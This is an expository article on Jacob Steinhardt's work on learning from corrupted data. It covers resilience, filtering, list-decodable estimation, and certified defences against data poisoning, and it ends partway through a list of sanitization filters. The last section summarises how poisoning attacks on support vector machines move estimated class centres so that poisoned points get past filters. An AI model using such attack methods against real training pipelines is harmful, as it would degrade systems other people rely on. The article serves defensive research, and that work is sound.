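# Jacob Steinhardt's research on learning from corrupted data

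## Estimating from partly corrupted data and the resilience condition

Robust statistics deals with estimation from data that is partly wrong. It goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s, but for decades it had no method that was both fast and accurate for data with many variables. Since about 2016, a number of computer scientists have returned to the subject, assuming that an adversary controls part of the dataset and wants to make the result wrong. Jacob Steinhardt began working on this as a doctoral student at Stanford. According to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*, he is now an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and chief executive of Transluce, a research lab he co-founded. In this work, he studies what a learning system can still get right when an adversary controls some of its training data. On his Stanford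 web page, he described the goal as systems "provably secure against all attacks under a meaningful and well-defined threat model", where a threat model is a precise statement of what the adversary knows and can change.

### The corruption game

The simplest version of the problem is estimating a mean. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) describes this as a game. An adversary sees (1 − ε)n honest points, which come from the distribution of interest, and adds εn arbitrary corrupted points. The learner receives all n points without being told which are corrupted, and must estimate μ, the mean of the honest points, as closely as possible. The adversary knows the learner's method, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible choice of the εn points.

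Other authors use slightly different rules. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, also let the adversary replace honest points. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, their notes on a lecture at MIT, point out that such a guarantee is useful even when nobody is attacking, because it also applies when a statistician's assumed distribution is slightly wrong. An adversary could have produced the same discrepancy by replacing a few points.

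No method can bound the error if the honest points can be anything, because the learner cannot tell a distant honest point from a distant corrupted one. No method can give a single good answer once ε reaches one half, because the adversary can then submit a shifted copy of the honest data, though a short list of candidate answers is still possible. Corruption also leaves an error that depends on ε, however much data the learner has. Without corruption, the ordinary average of n points in d dimensions has an error of order √(d/n), which goes to zero as n grows.

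In one dimension, the median works well. If the honest points come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and 10% of the data is corrupted, an adversary can move the median by at most 0.14, by putting all the corrupted points on one side.

### What goes wrong in high dimension

Now suppose the honest points are standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions. A typical honest point is about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, and nearly all of them are within two or three units of that distance. The adversary puts the corrupted 10% at a single location, the honest mean plus 1 in every coordinate, which is also 100 from the mean. Discarding distant points therefore cannot separate the two groups. The corrupted points' individual coordinates don't look unusual either, because about one honest point in six exceeds the mean by more than 1 in any given coordinate.

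The damage is still large, because the average moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, which over 10,000 coordinates adds up to a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Taking the median of each coordinate does worse. Each median moves by 0.14, as in the one-dimensional case, and all move in the same direction, for a total distance of about 14. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) give the coordinatewise median's general error rate as ε√d, whereas the best possible error for a Gaussian is of order ε, regardless of d. Diakonikolas and Kane report the same ε√d failure for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tukey's high-dimensional median reaches the right rate, but computing it requires combining information from infinitely many directions and is NP-hard in general.

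The adversary cannot hide the direction in which the corrupted points lie. Suppose we project every point onto the line from the honest mean to the corrupted location. Along this line, the honest points have variance 1 and the corrupted points are all 100 from the honest mean. The variance of the mixture is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100², or about 900. Given enough points, clean data of this kind would never have such a large variance in any direction.

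In general, an adversary cannot shift the mean a lot without also causing a large, visible rise in the variance. Suppose the adversary moves a fraction ε of the data by a distance r in the same direction. This shifts the mean by εr and adds about ε(1 − ε)r² to the variance along that direction. If ε = 0.1 and the adversary wants to add no more than 1 to the variance, r must stay below about 3.3, so the mean can shift by only about 0.33.

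### Filtering by the top eigenvector

The learner can find which direction to inspect by computing the top eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, which is the direction in which the data varies most. The top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) gives a compact version of the resulting algorithm. Every point starts with the same weight. The algorithm computes the weighted mean and covariance, and if the top eigenvalue is below a fixed constant, it stops and outputs the mean. Otherwise, it scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector, multiplies each point's weight by 1 − (score / highest score), and repeats with the new weights.

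In the example, one pass is enough. The contaminated mean is 10 along the bad direction. Each corrupted point therefore scores (100 − 10)² = 8,100, while an honest point scores about 101 on average, so the corrupted points lose all their weight and the honest points lose little more than 1% of theirs. The variance along that direction drops back to about 1, and the algorithm stops.

An adversary who knows about the filter will spread the corrupted points over many directions at moderate distances. The filter may then need many passes, each of which takes some weight from honest points. The proof shows that each pass takes more from the corrupted ones. The weighted scores add up to the top eigenvalue, λ. The honest points' part of this sum is their own variance, which is small by assumption, plus the squared displacement of the current mean, which is at most of order ελ. For large λ and ε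 up to 0.1, this part is less than λ/2. The corrupted points therefore hold more than half of the total score and lose more than half of the weight removed. Since they started with only a share ε of the total weight, the honest points lose at most ε as well. Each pass brings at least one point's weight to zero, so the process ends after at most 2εn + 1 passes, and the output then lies within order √ε of the honest mean. This argument breaks down at ε of about 0.13.

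Steinhardt did not invent this approach. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found the first efficient high-dimensional methods in 2016. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and his co-authors obtained an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala assumed only bounded fourth moments, but their error was of order √(ε log d), which grows with the dimension d. Diakonikolas and his co-authors received the 2026 Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. SIGACT's prize citation, *The 2026 Gödel Prize is awarded to* (2026), singles out the link between a shifted mean and an abnormally large spectrum. In a commentary on their work for Communications of the ACM, Steinhardt described filtering as a general recipe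 in which one checks the data for a property that would make estimation easy and, if the property fails, uses the evidence of failure to remove points and tries again.

### The resilience condition

The early algorithms came with analyses specific to Gaussians or to some other family of distributions. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant asked a prior question: which property of the honest data makes accurate estimation possible at all, if computing time is no object? Their answer is resilience. A set S of points is (σ, δ)-resilient around μ if every subset T of S that contains at least (1 − δ)|S| points satisfies

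‖ (1/|T|) Σ_{i∈T} (x_i − μ) ‖ ≤ σ.

In other words, nobody can move the mean by more than σ by deleting a share δ of the points, however cleverly they choose the deletions. Write σ*(δ) for the smallest σ that works. The theorem is that for any ε below one half the learner can estimate the honest mean with an error of at most

2σ*(ε/(1 − ε)).

It may seem odd that a condition about deletions should protect against additions. The proof makes the connection plain.

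Let S be the honest set, with (1 − ε)n points, and let δ = ε/(1 − ε) and σ = σ*(δ). The learner searches the whole dataset for any set S′ of (1 − ε)n points that is (σ, δ)-resilient around some centre μ′, and outputs μ′. Such a set always exists, because S is one. S and S′ each leave out εn of the n points, so their overlap T has at least (1 − 2ε)n points. T therefore contains at least a fraction (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − δ of S, and because S is resilient, the mean of T is within σ of μ. S′ is the same size as S and equally resilient, so the mean of T is also within σ of μ′. By the triangle inequality, μ and μ′ are at most 2σ apart.

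The learner never has to identify the honest points. S′ may well contain corrupted points, but they can't move its mean far. If a group of points did, deleting that group would shift the mean a long way back, so S′ would not be resilient.

Calculating the bound requires an assumption about the honest data. Suppose its variance is at most 1 in every direction, and we delete a share δ of the points. If the mean of the remaining points lies a distance a from μ along some direction, the mean of the deleted points must lie a(1 − δ)/δ from μ on the other side. These two displacements contribute a²(1 − δ)/δ to the variance, which is at most 1, so a is at most √(δ/(1 − δ)). For ε = 0.1, δ is 1/9, so the mean can move by at most √(1/8) ≈ 0.354 and the learner's error is at most twice that, about 0.71. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension, so it also holds in the 10,000-dimensional example, where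 the average was off by 10 and the coordinatewise median by 14. If the honest points are exactly Gaussian, the same reasoning gives about 0.43, because fewer points lie far from the mean and deleting a share δ moves it less.

No method can bring the error close to zero under the variance assumption alone. A one-dimensional example that Bahng and Zhang describe shows why, and it carries over to the game with added points. Suppose the learner sees 90% of the points at 0 and 10% at 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16. The honest points may all be at 0, with the adversary having added the rest, so that the honest mean is 0. Or the honest points may have this same 90–10 split, with the adversary having added more points in the same proportions, so that the honest mean is 0.316. The honest variance is below 1 either way. Because the data are identical in both cases, the learner's estimate must be off by at least 0.158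 in one of them. So √ε is the best possible rate, and a better method could improve only the constant in front of it.

Steinhardt and his co-authors also showed that resilience around the mean is equivalent to having thin tails, meaning that along every direction, the most extreme share of the distribution must not have too large an average. This makes the condition easy to check for familiar families of distributions. If the kth moments are bounded, deleting a share ε can move the mean by order ε^(1 − 1/k), which is √ε for the variance (k = 2) and approaches ε as k grows. They also applied the condition to discrete distributions and to recovering communities in random graphs. They acknowledged that special cases of it are implicit in earlier work, including the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Those cases typically appeared alongside other, stronger assumptions, and no one had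 noticed that resilience suffices by itself.

### From existence to an efficient algorithm

The method given by the proof is impractical. With 100 points of which 10 are corrupted, it would have to examine about 17 trillion subsets of 90, and the count grows exponentially with n. Checking even one subset can be hard. The University of Washington notes cite a result by Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li that certifying resilience is NP-hard in some parameter ranges if the small-set expansion hypothesis, a standard conjecture about graphs, is true.

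Bounded variance is the extra condition that makes the problem tractable. It is easy to check in all directions at once, since one eigenvalue computation finds the direction of largest variance. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if the uncorrupted points have variance at most σ₀² in every direction and ε is at most 1/4, then a polynomial-time algorithm attains an error of order σ₀√ε. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the algorithm combines a singular value decomposition with a filtering step much like the one above, except that it tries to reconstruct each point as an average of many others and lowers the weight of the points it reconstructs poorly.

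Resilience, which looks like a purely combinatorial condition, comes close to bounded variance, the condition that algorithms can use. Steinhardt and his coauthors proved that if a set's mean stays nearly the same when any half of its points are deleted, then the set contains a core of at least half its points with bounded variance, and the bound does not get worse as the dimension grows. This holds for Euclidean distance and for a wider class of distance measures (strongly convex norms). It fails for some others, and it fails if bounded variance is replaced by bounded third moments.

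Efficient algorithms have weaker error guarantees. When the honest data is Gaussian, the variance condition uses little of what is known about it, so the error is of order √ε instead of close to ε. The constants are also larger. If honest variance is at most 2 in every direction and ε = 0.1, exhaustive search guarantees an error of at most 1. The constants in the University of Washington's analysis of the filter give about 3, though part of the difference is due to a stronger adversary, who may also delete honest points. In low dimension the plain average would often do as well as this, but in 10,000 dimensions 3 is much better than the plain average's 10.

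### The 2018 thesis

Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, which he wrote at Stanford under Percy Liang, follows the same order. Steinhardt (2018), in *Robust learning*, begins with resilience as the condition under which estimation is possible, shows that the resulting bounds are tight in many cases, and then turns to finite samples. A distribution can be resilient while a sample from it is not, because a few extreme uncorrupted points may be enough to move the sample mean. The *Resilience* paper deals with this by pruning. With high probability, some subset containing a share 1 − ε of the sample is nearly as resilient as the distribution, and the learner can treat the remaining uncorrupted points as if the adversary had placed them. For bounded moments, the proof requires about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² points, or about eleven million for 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and his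 coauthors thought the d^1.5 was an artefact of their proof and expected the true requirement to grow only slightly faster than d.

The rest of the thesis is about efficient algorithms, which Steinhardt sorts into two classes. The first estimates moments, as the variance-based method does. The second uses duality, which is also relevant to data with a corrupted majority. Both require bounds on certain moments of the data. He applies them to mean estimation, clustering and stochastic optimization, the kind of procedure used to fit most machine learning models.

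### Generalized resilience

In the work above, the target is mostly a mean, and the corruption is a small share of arbitrarily wrong points. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2022) relaxed both restrictions in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt went beyond the mean by replacing distance from μ with an arbitrary loss, a measure of how badly a set of parameters fits a distribution. The preprint version (2019) states two requirements. The best parameters for the honest distribution must still do well after any share ε of it is deleted, and any parameters that do well on what remains after such a deletion must do reasonably well on the whole. The overlap argument then works almost unchanged. If two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event), deleting a share ε from each can leave the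 same distribution, which serves as the overlap T. For the mean, the two requirements reduce to ordinary resilience and the familiar factor of 2.

For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues improved on an earlier method by Klivans and colleagues. Under conditions on the fourth moments of the inputs and of the prediction errors, they obtained an excess loss of order ε from somewhat more than d/ε² samples, while the earlier method had reached only √ε under the same conditions. The two results are not fully comparable, because Zhu and colleagues' estimator picks the distribution closest to the observed data from all well-behaved distributions, and they could compute such estimators efficiently only in some cases.

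A biased sensor shifts every reading a little instead of spoiling a fraction of them. Zhu and colleagues modelled this kind of corruption with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the adversary can change the distribution by at most ε in this distance, the mean can shift by no more than ε. The second moment, however, can change without limit, because an adversary can move a share ε/B of the points from the centre out to a distance B, which raises the second moment by εB, and B can be as large as the adversary likes. Estimating second moments therefore again requires some condition on the honest data. Zhu and colleagues used a version of generalized resilience adapted to this distance to give the first finite-sample guarantees for second moments and linear regression under this kind of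 corruption.

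## Learning when most of the data is corrupted

The methods so far require a majority of the data to be honest. Once half the data is corrupted, the adversary can make the corrupted points a shifted copy of the honest ones, so no single estimate is guaranteed to be accurate. If only 10% of the points are honest, the adversary can make nine such copies and place them far from the honest cluster and from one another. The learner then cannot identify the real cluster from the data, but it can return the means of all ten, one of which is right.

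This kind of guarantee is called list-decodable learning. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return a short list of possible messages when a transmission contains too many errors to identify a single one. Balcan, Blum and Vempala proposed the guarantee for clustering in 2008, but their lists could grow exponentially with the dimension. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave an efficient algorithm whose list has about 1/α entries in any dimension, where α is the uncorrupted fraction of the data.

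Charikar and colleagues explain why a short list is always enough, even if the adversary doesn't make neat copies, using a version of the overlap argument behind resilience. Suppose α = 0.1 and the honest points have variance at most σ² in every direction. If we keep only 5% of the honest points, however we choose them, their mean moves by at most √19 σ ≈ 4.4σ. We then search the data for sets that share this property and contain 10% of all n points. We collect these sets one by one, as long as each new set has at most 5% of its points in common with any earlier one.

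The collection can contain at most 19 sets. Twenty sets would contain 2n points, counting repetitions, and their 190 pairs would share at most 0.005n points each, or 0.95n in total. They would therefore cover at least 1.05n different points, but there are only n. When the search ends, the honest set is either in the collection or shares more than 5% of its points with a set that is. The mean of the shared points lies within 4.4σ of both sets' means, so at least one set in the collection has a mean within 8.7σ of the honest mean. This is useful in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical honest point may be 100σ from the mean. The search takes exponential time.

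### Choosing from the list with verified data

A learner who can check a few points by hand can produce a single answer instead of a list. Charikar and colleagues called this semi-verified learning. The learner has a large dataset, of which a fraction α is honest, and k verified points known to come from the honest distribution. The motivating examples were crowdsourced data and unreliable sensors, where careful checking is possible but expensive.

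The two models reduce to each other. Given a list of m candidates, a learner needs only about log m verified points to pick a good one. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, describe how to do this for Gaussian data. For each pair of well-separated candidates, the learner projects the verified points onto the line joining the two, and the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as their average wins. A candidate close to the honest mean wins all its comparisons with high probability, and any other unbeaten candidate must lie near it. Few points are enough because each comparison is one-dimensional. By contrast, the average of 100 verified points in 10,000 dimensions is off by about √(10,000/100) = 10 standard deviations.

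In the other direction, suppose some method works with k verified points. A learner with no verified points can draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and run the method. It repeats this many times and returns the list of answers. All k points are honest with probability about α^k, so a small multiple of (1/α)^k attempts will probably include at least one that uses only honest points. For example, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including an honest pair when α = 0.1 and k = 2.

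### The ellipse algorithm

Charikar and colleagues' efficient algorithm applies to more than mean estimation. Each data point i has a convex loss function f_i(w), which measures how badly the parameters w fit that point. For mean estimation, f_i(w) can be half the squared distance from w to the point; for regression, it is the squared prediction error. The goal is to find parameters with a low value of f̄, the average loss over the honest distribution. The algorithm searches within a region of radius r, and w* minimizes f̄ in that region.

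The difficulty of a problem depends on how widely the honest points' gradients scatter. Writing H for the set of honest points, the paper defines

S = max over w of (1/√|H|) · ‖ [∇f_i(w) − ∇f̄(w)]_{i∈H} ‖_op.

The matrix in brackets has one column per honest point, and its operator norm is its largest singular value. S² is therefore the mean squared deviation of the honest gradients in the direction where they vary most, at the w that maximizes this deviation. For mean estimation, S is close to σ when the sample is large. The adversary cannot influence S because the definition involves only honest points.

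The main theorem says that the algorithm finds an ellipse containing some w with

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ 18 · S · r / √α.

The ellipse's squared semi-axes sum to at most 6r²/α, where the sum is the trace of the matrix Y that describes the ellipse. For α = 0.1 this bound is 60r², whereas the sum for a ball of radius r in 10,000 dimensions is 10,000r². The untrusted data has therefore ruled out nearly all directions, but the theorem does not identify the good w inside the ellipse.

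The algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every data point its own parameter vector w_i and a weight c_i, initially 1. Choose the vectors and an ellipse around the origin so as to minimize Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ·trace(Y), with every w_i inside the ellipse. The constant λ sets the price of a larger ellipse.
2. If the trace is at most 6r²/α, stop.
3. Otherwise, test each point. Look for the average of the points' parameter vectors that fits point i best, with no vector receiving a weight above 2/(αn). This cap forces the average to draw on at least αn/2 points. Let z_i be the loss of this average on point i minus the loss of w_i.
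4. Multiply each weight c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max, where z_max is the largest z_i among points that still have weight, and return to step 1.

In ordinary fitting, all points share one parameter vector, so a single corrupted point with an extreme loss can move it arbitrarily far. Here, each point has its own vector, and a corrupted point's loss depends only on that point's vector. A corrupted point can affect the honest points' vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipse that contains all the vectors. If the ellipse is too large, each honest point's vector can fit that point's noise, so the proof must show that the adversary cannot enlarge the ellipse much.

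The penalty on the trace doesn't prevent this by itself, because a corrupted point's loss may be so steep that stretching the ellipse towards its target lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. The test in step 3 deals with such points. An honest point has αn − 1 others like it, and an average of their vectors fits it nearly as well as its own vector does. A lone corrupted point with a distant target has no similar points, so it gets a high score and loses weight. Whenever the trace is above the limit, the honest points lose at most a share α/2 of the weight removed in that pass, so they lose at most αn/2 in all, which is half their starting weight. The process ends for the same reason as filtering does.

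Corrupted points can pass the test if a large group of them fits the same false answer. Such a group needs roughly αn/2 points, so the data can contain only about 2/α of these groups. The ellipse in effect contains their false answers along with the true one. Each group can stretch it by up to r in one new direction, adding at most r² to the trace, which gives an intuition for the limit of order r²/α.

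### Means, clusters and classifiers

For mean estimation, Charikar and colleagues turned the ellipse into a list. After one run, most honest points' vectors lie much closer than r to the true mean. The algorithm groups nearby vectors and runs again inside each group with a smaller radius, halving the radius at each round. A careless grouping might cut the honest points in two, so it uses several random partitions, each of which keeps them together with probability 7/8, and adopts positions on which at least half of the runs agree. The starting radius r drops out of the final bound. If the honest distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction and n is at least d/α, the result is a list of order 1/α candidates, one of which has an error of order

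σ√(log(2/α)/α).

For α = 0.1 this is √(3.0/0.1) σ ≈ 5.5σ, from about 100,000 points in 10,000 dimensions. Both figures omit constants, so the 5.5 shows only the scale of the error. If α is at least 0.51, the list can consist of a single answer. But the error doesn't vanish as α approaches 1, so filtering is better when little of the data is corrupted.

The same result gives a method for clustering. In a mixture of k distributions, one can treat any one component as the honest data and all the others as corrupted. The list must contain a mean close to that component's, and since the argument applies to every component, a single list covers them all. Almost every point is assigned a candidate near its own component's mean, provided the means are separated by somewhat more than σ/√α. With k clusters of equal size, the required separation is σ√k up to logarithmic factors. This matched the best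 efficient methods of the time, even though those methods assumed little or no corruption. The algorithm may split a real cluster in two, because an adversary can place a fake cluster beside it.

Linear classification shows the limits of the main theorem. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on which side of a plane an input lies, and the learner uses the logistic loss. Then S and r are constants of moderate size, so the bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, which is about 3 for α = 0.1 before multiplying by the factor of 18. But a classifier with w = 0, which ignores its input, has a loss of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the theorem guarantees no more than the learner could achieve without any data.

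Clustering the vectors doesn't help with losses of this kind, since they lack the strong curvature that clustering needs. A single verified point can still make the ellipse useful for losses that depend on w only through its inner product with the input. The learner picks the w in the ellipse that best fits that point. Random noise in one point would normally cause an error proportional to r√d, but restricting w to the ellipse replaces √d with 1/√α. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, the error is then proportional to about 3r instead of 100r.

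### How much accuracy is possible

Charikar and colleagues' upper bound on the error grows as 1/√α, up to a logarithmic factor, as the honest share α of the data falls. Their lower bound grows only as √log(1/α), and they left the true rate open. At α = 0.1 the two expressions equal 3.2 and 1.5, but at α = 0.001 they equal 32 and 2.6.

The best achievable error depends on what the learner may assume about the honest data. If it assumes only that the honest points have bounded variance, no short list can guarantee an error of smaller order than 1/√α. Suppose α = 0.1 and each of a point's 10,000 coordinates is independently 3.16 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. For any given coordinate, the tenth of the points with 3.16 there could be the honest ones, since their variance is below 1 in every direction. That makes 10,000 possible honest means, any two of which are about 4 apart. If a list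 has fewer than 10,000 entries, at least one of these means is 2 or more away from every entry. With smaller α, the same construction forces an error of order 1/√α.

Charikar and colleagues proved their lower bound for honest data that is Gaussian with unknown covariance. The adversary adds points until the whole dataset looks like one standard Gaussian centred at zero. If a tenth of the data is honest, its mean could lie 1.27 from zero in any direction, as long as the honest data is narrower in that direction. This leaves so many possibilities that even 2^(d−1) candidate means in d dimensions all miss the honest mean by at least 0.32 with probability one half. In 10,000 dimensions, a learner needs at least about 3,000 verified points to reliably get an error below 0.32.

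Stronger assumptions about the honest data allow smaller errors. *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (Kothari and Steinhardt, 2017) replaces bounds on variance with bounds on higher moments, which limit extreme points more tightly. An eigenvalue calculation finds the direction of largest variance, but no comparably efficient method is known for finding the direction in which the average 2t-th power of the deviations is largest. The sum-of-squares method instead computes an upper bound on this average, by writing the gap between the two as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. Kothari and Steinhardt proved that this bound doesn't grow with the dimension for distributions satisfying a Poincaré inequality, a wide class that includes all Gaussians with bounded variance.

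For k equal clusters, the method needs a separation of order k^(1/t). With 100 clusters and eighth moments (t = 4), that is about 3.2, compared with 10 for methods based on variance, ignoring constants. The running time is (nd)^O(t), so each gain in accuracy takes much more computation. The method recovers exactly k means if there are at most an eighth as many corrupted points as points in the smallest cluster. Otherwise, it returns a list whose length is of order 1/α. With a single cluster and a small corrupted share ε, its error matches the rate that resilience gives for bounded 2t-th moments.

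Later researchers have built on this work. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) uses Kothari and Steinhardt's list-decodable algorithm as a subroutine to find the means of some components of a mixture while treating the others as corruption. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) studies a norm closely related to the moment bound, and its statistical applications include list-decodable estimation.

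Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2018 that the rate √log(1/α) is attainable with a list of order 1/α if the honest data is Gaussian with a known covariance. Their argument, as Chen and colleagues retell it, starts from candidate means that are at least 10√log(1/α) standard deviations apart. If every point in space is assigned to its nearest candidate, a Gaussian centered at any candidate has at least half of its mass in that candidate's region. The region of any candidate that could be the honest mean must therefore contain at least a fraction α/2 of the data. The regions don't overlap, so only order 1/α such candidates can exist.

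No list of polynomial size in 1/α can achieve an error better than √log(1/α), but Chen and colleagues found that a longer list can. For an error of η standard deviations, a list of size exp(C·log²(1/α)/η²) is enough for some constant C, and a list of the same form with a different constant is necessary. The size does not depend on the dimension, which is consistent with the earlier lower bound because the adversary there exploited the learner's ignorance of the covariance. When candidates are close together, a Gaussian may have less than half of its mass in its own region. The proof therefore uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum probability a region gains when it is thickened, to show that too many candidates would together require more data than there is.

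Such lists are long. For α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the exponent is about 21 even with C = 1, so the list has 1.6 billion candidates. Verified points make the result more useful, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Ignoring constants, about 85 would be enough here, whereas averaging verified points alone would require 40,000 in 10,000 dimensions. But the algorithm's running time includes a term of order d^21 in this example, so it is impractical even though it is polynomial for fixed α and η.

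When each source supplies several pieces of information, verified data can compensate for an even smaller honest share. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered reviewers who each rate r randomly chosen items as good or bad. If the honest reviewers make no mistakes and their share α exceeds 1/2^r, a constant number of verified ratings is enough to recover nearly all the true ones. With ten ratings per reviewer, just over one reviewer in 1,024 has to be honest. For any ten items, the correct pattern of ratings then makes up more than 1/1,024 of the reviews, so at least one of the 1,024 possible patterns must be rarer than that, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers, and the learner uses the verified ratings to choose between them. If α is exactly 1/2^r, the adversary can make all patterns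 equally common, and the learner gets no information from the reviews. The method requires on the order of n^r reviewers for n items, which is 10^30 for 1,000 items and ten ratings each.

How best to combine verified and untrusted data was still an open problem in late 2025. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) studied a more general setting in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupted. Semi-verified learning is the extreme case, where that probability is zero for a few points and close to one for the rest. Their estimator discards points whose probability of corruption is above a threshold and applies a robust method to the others. This is optimal up to a constant factor for data within a bounded region and for one-dimensional Gaussians. In the semi-verified case, however, it discards the whole untrusted dataset,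 and its error bound grows with the dimension, unlike the guarantees of Charikar and colleagues. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that such high-dimensional problems need a new measure of how much information unreliable points carry. Three months later, Chen and colleagues still listed the optimal semi-verified rates as unknown.

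## Experiments on certifying and breaking defences against poisoned data

The theorems above hold for particular algorithms, often with large or unstated constants. Someone who runs a spam filter needs a figure for how well a given defence protects their own model and dataset. The usual defence, data sanitization, removes suspicious-looking points before training. The usual way to evaluate it is to run known attacks against it. Passing such a test proves little, because the possible attacks are nearly unlimited and an attacker who knows the defence can design a new attack against it.

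In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang computed a bound on the harm that any attack within a threat model could do. The attacker knows the n honest training points and the defender's procedure, and adds εn corrupted points to raise the average error on new data. For example, ε = 0.3 means 30 corrupted points for every 100 honest ones, or 23% of the total. The attacker cannot alter honest points, because that would require breaking into the system, whereas adding points may take only a new user account.

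### Bounding every attack at once

The defence combines two filters, both based on the centre of each class (the mean of its points). The sphere filter discards any point too far from the centre of its own class. The slab filter also discards distant points, but measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. F is the set of points that pass both filters.

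The defender then trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier with parameters θ, on the remaining points by minimizing the hinge loss ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), where x is the input and the label y is +1 or −1. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most 7% of points are misclassified. The loss has no upper limit, so a few corrupted points can do a lot of damage.

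Writing H for the honest points and P for the corrupted ones, the minimax loss is

M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) · Σ_{(x,y) ∈ H ∪ P} ℓ(θ; x, y).

The attacker chooses P, and the defender then fits the best θ to everything. M is hard to compute directly because each candidate P requires a new fit. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore swapped the minimum and the maximum. In the swapped game, the defender commits to θ first and the attacker responds to it. This can only help the attacker, so the result is an upper bound on M. It is also much simpler, since the best response to a fixed θ is to put all εn points wherever in F the loss is highest. For every θ,

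M ≤ U(θ) = (average loss of θ on H) + ε · max_{(x,y) ∈ F} ℓ(θ; x, y).

Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.05 on the honest points, and no point that passes the filters has a loss above 2. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, whatever the attacker does. If the filters let through a point with a loss of 20, the same θ gives a weaker bound of 0.65.

To find a good θ, the algorithm repeatedly computes the worst point in F for the current θ and then adjusts θ to lower U. The lowest value of U it finds is the certificate. The worst points it finds also form an attack, and training on them gives a lower bound on M. For convex losses, the gap between the certificate and this lower bound is at most the algorithm's average regret (how much worse its successive choices of θ did, on average, than the best fixed θ). This regret shrinks as the dataset grows, so on large datasets the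 attack nearly reaches the certificate.

Using M to bound the error on new data relies on two approximations. The training loss on the honest points must be close to the test loss, which is reasonable for a well-regularized model with enough data. The filters must also keep the honest points that strongly affect the model, because the calculation assumes that no honest points are removed. If either approximation fails, the true error can exceed the certificate.

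### Results for support vector machines

The first experiments used filters that knew the true class centres. Real defenders don't have this information, but if even these filters fail, ordinary ones are unlikely to work. Steinhardt and colleagues tested them on two image datasets: MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, with 1,800 photographs represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. With 30% poison, none of their attacks raised the error above 4% on either dataset, and the certified bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The classes are well separated, so a point that passes the filters cannot shift the boundary between them very far. Two simpler attacks, flipping labels and following the gradient of the test loss, did much less damage than the algorithm's attack, so a defender who tried only those would have learned little about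 the worst case.

On the IMDB dataset of 25,000 film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filters used the true centres. Each review has 89,527 features, one for each word in the vocabulary, and most have little bearing on whether the review is favourable. These irrelevant features make F much larger without moving the classes further apart, so the attacker has many points to choose from. The upper bounds were also much looser for text than for images, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts.

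A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that includes the corrupted points. With 30% poison, an attack that exploited this raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, ten times the highest error with true centres, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The corrupted points move the estimated centres, which turns the line between them, and the slab filter then accepts points that it should reject. The sphere filter alone is too weak to stop them. With 5% poison or less, the centres move too little for the attack to work, and the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12. The vulnerability comes from estimating the centres with the ordinary mean, for which the first section described robust replacements.

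The certificates help to assess a defence at the design stage, but they do not guarantee the performance of a deployed model. Computing them requires clean data already separated from the poisoned data, and a defender who had that would not need a filter. A defender can instead certify a defence on several clean datasets and hope that it works about as well on similar data. The bounds also require a convex loss, so they do not account for the possibility that an attacker might steer a neural network's training towards a bad local minimum.

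### Breaking five common defences

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, took the attacker's side. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of points in each class. Besides distance from the class centre and the slab, these measured

- a point's loss under a model trained on all the data,
- its distance from a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the data, and
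- its distance from its nearest neighbours.

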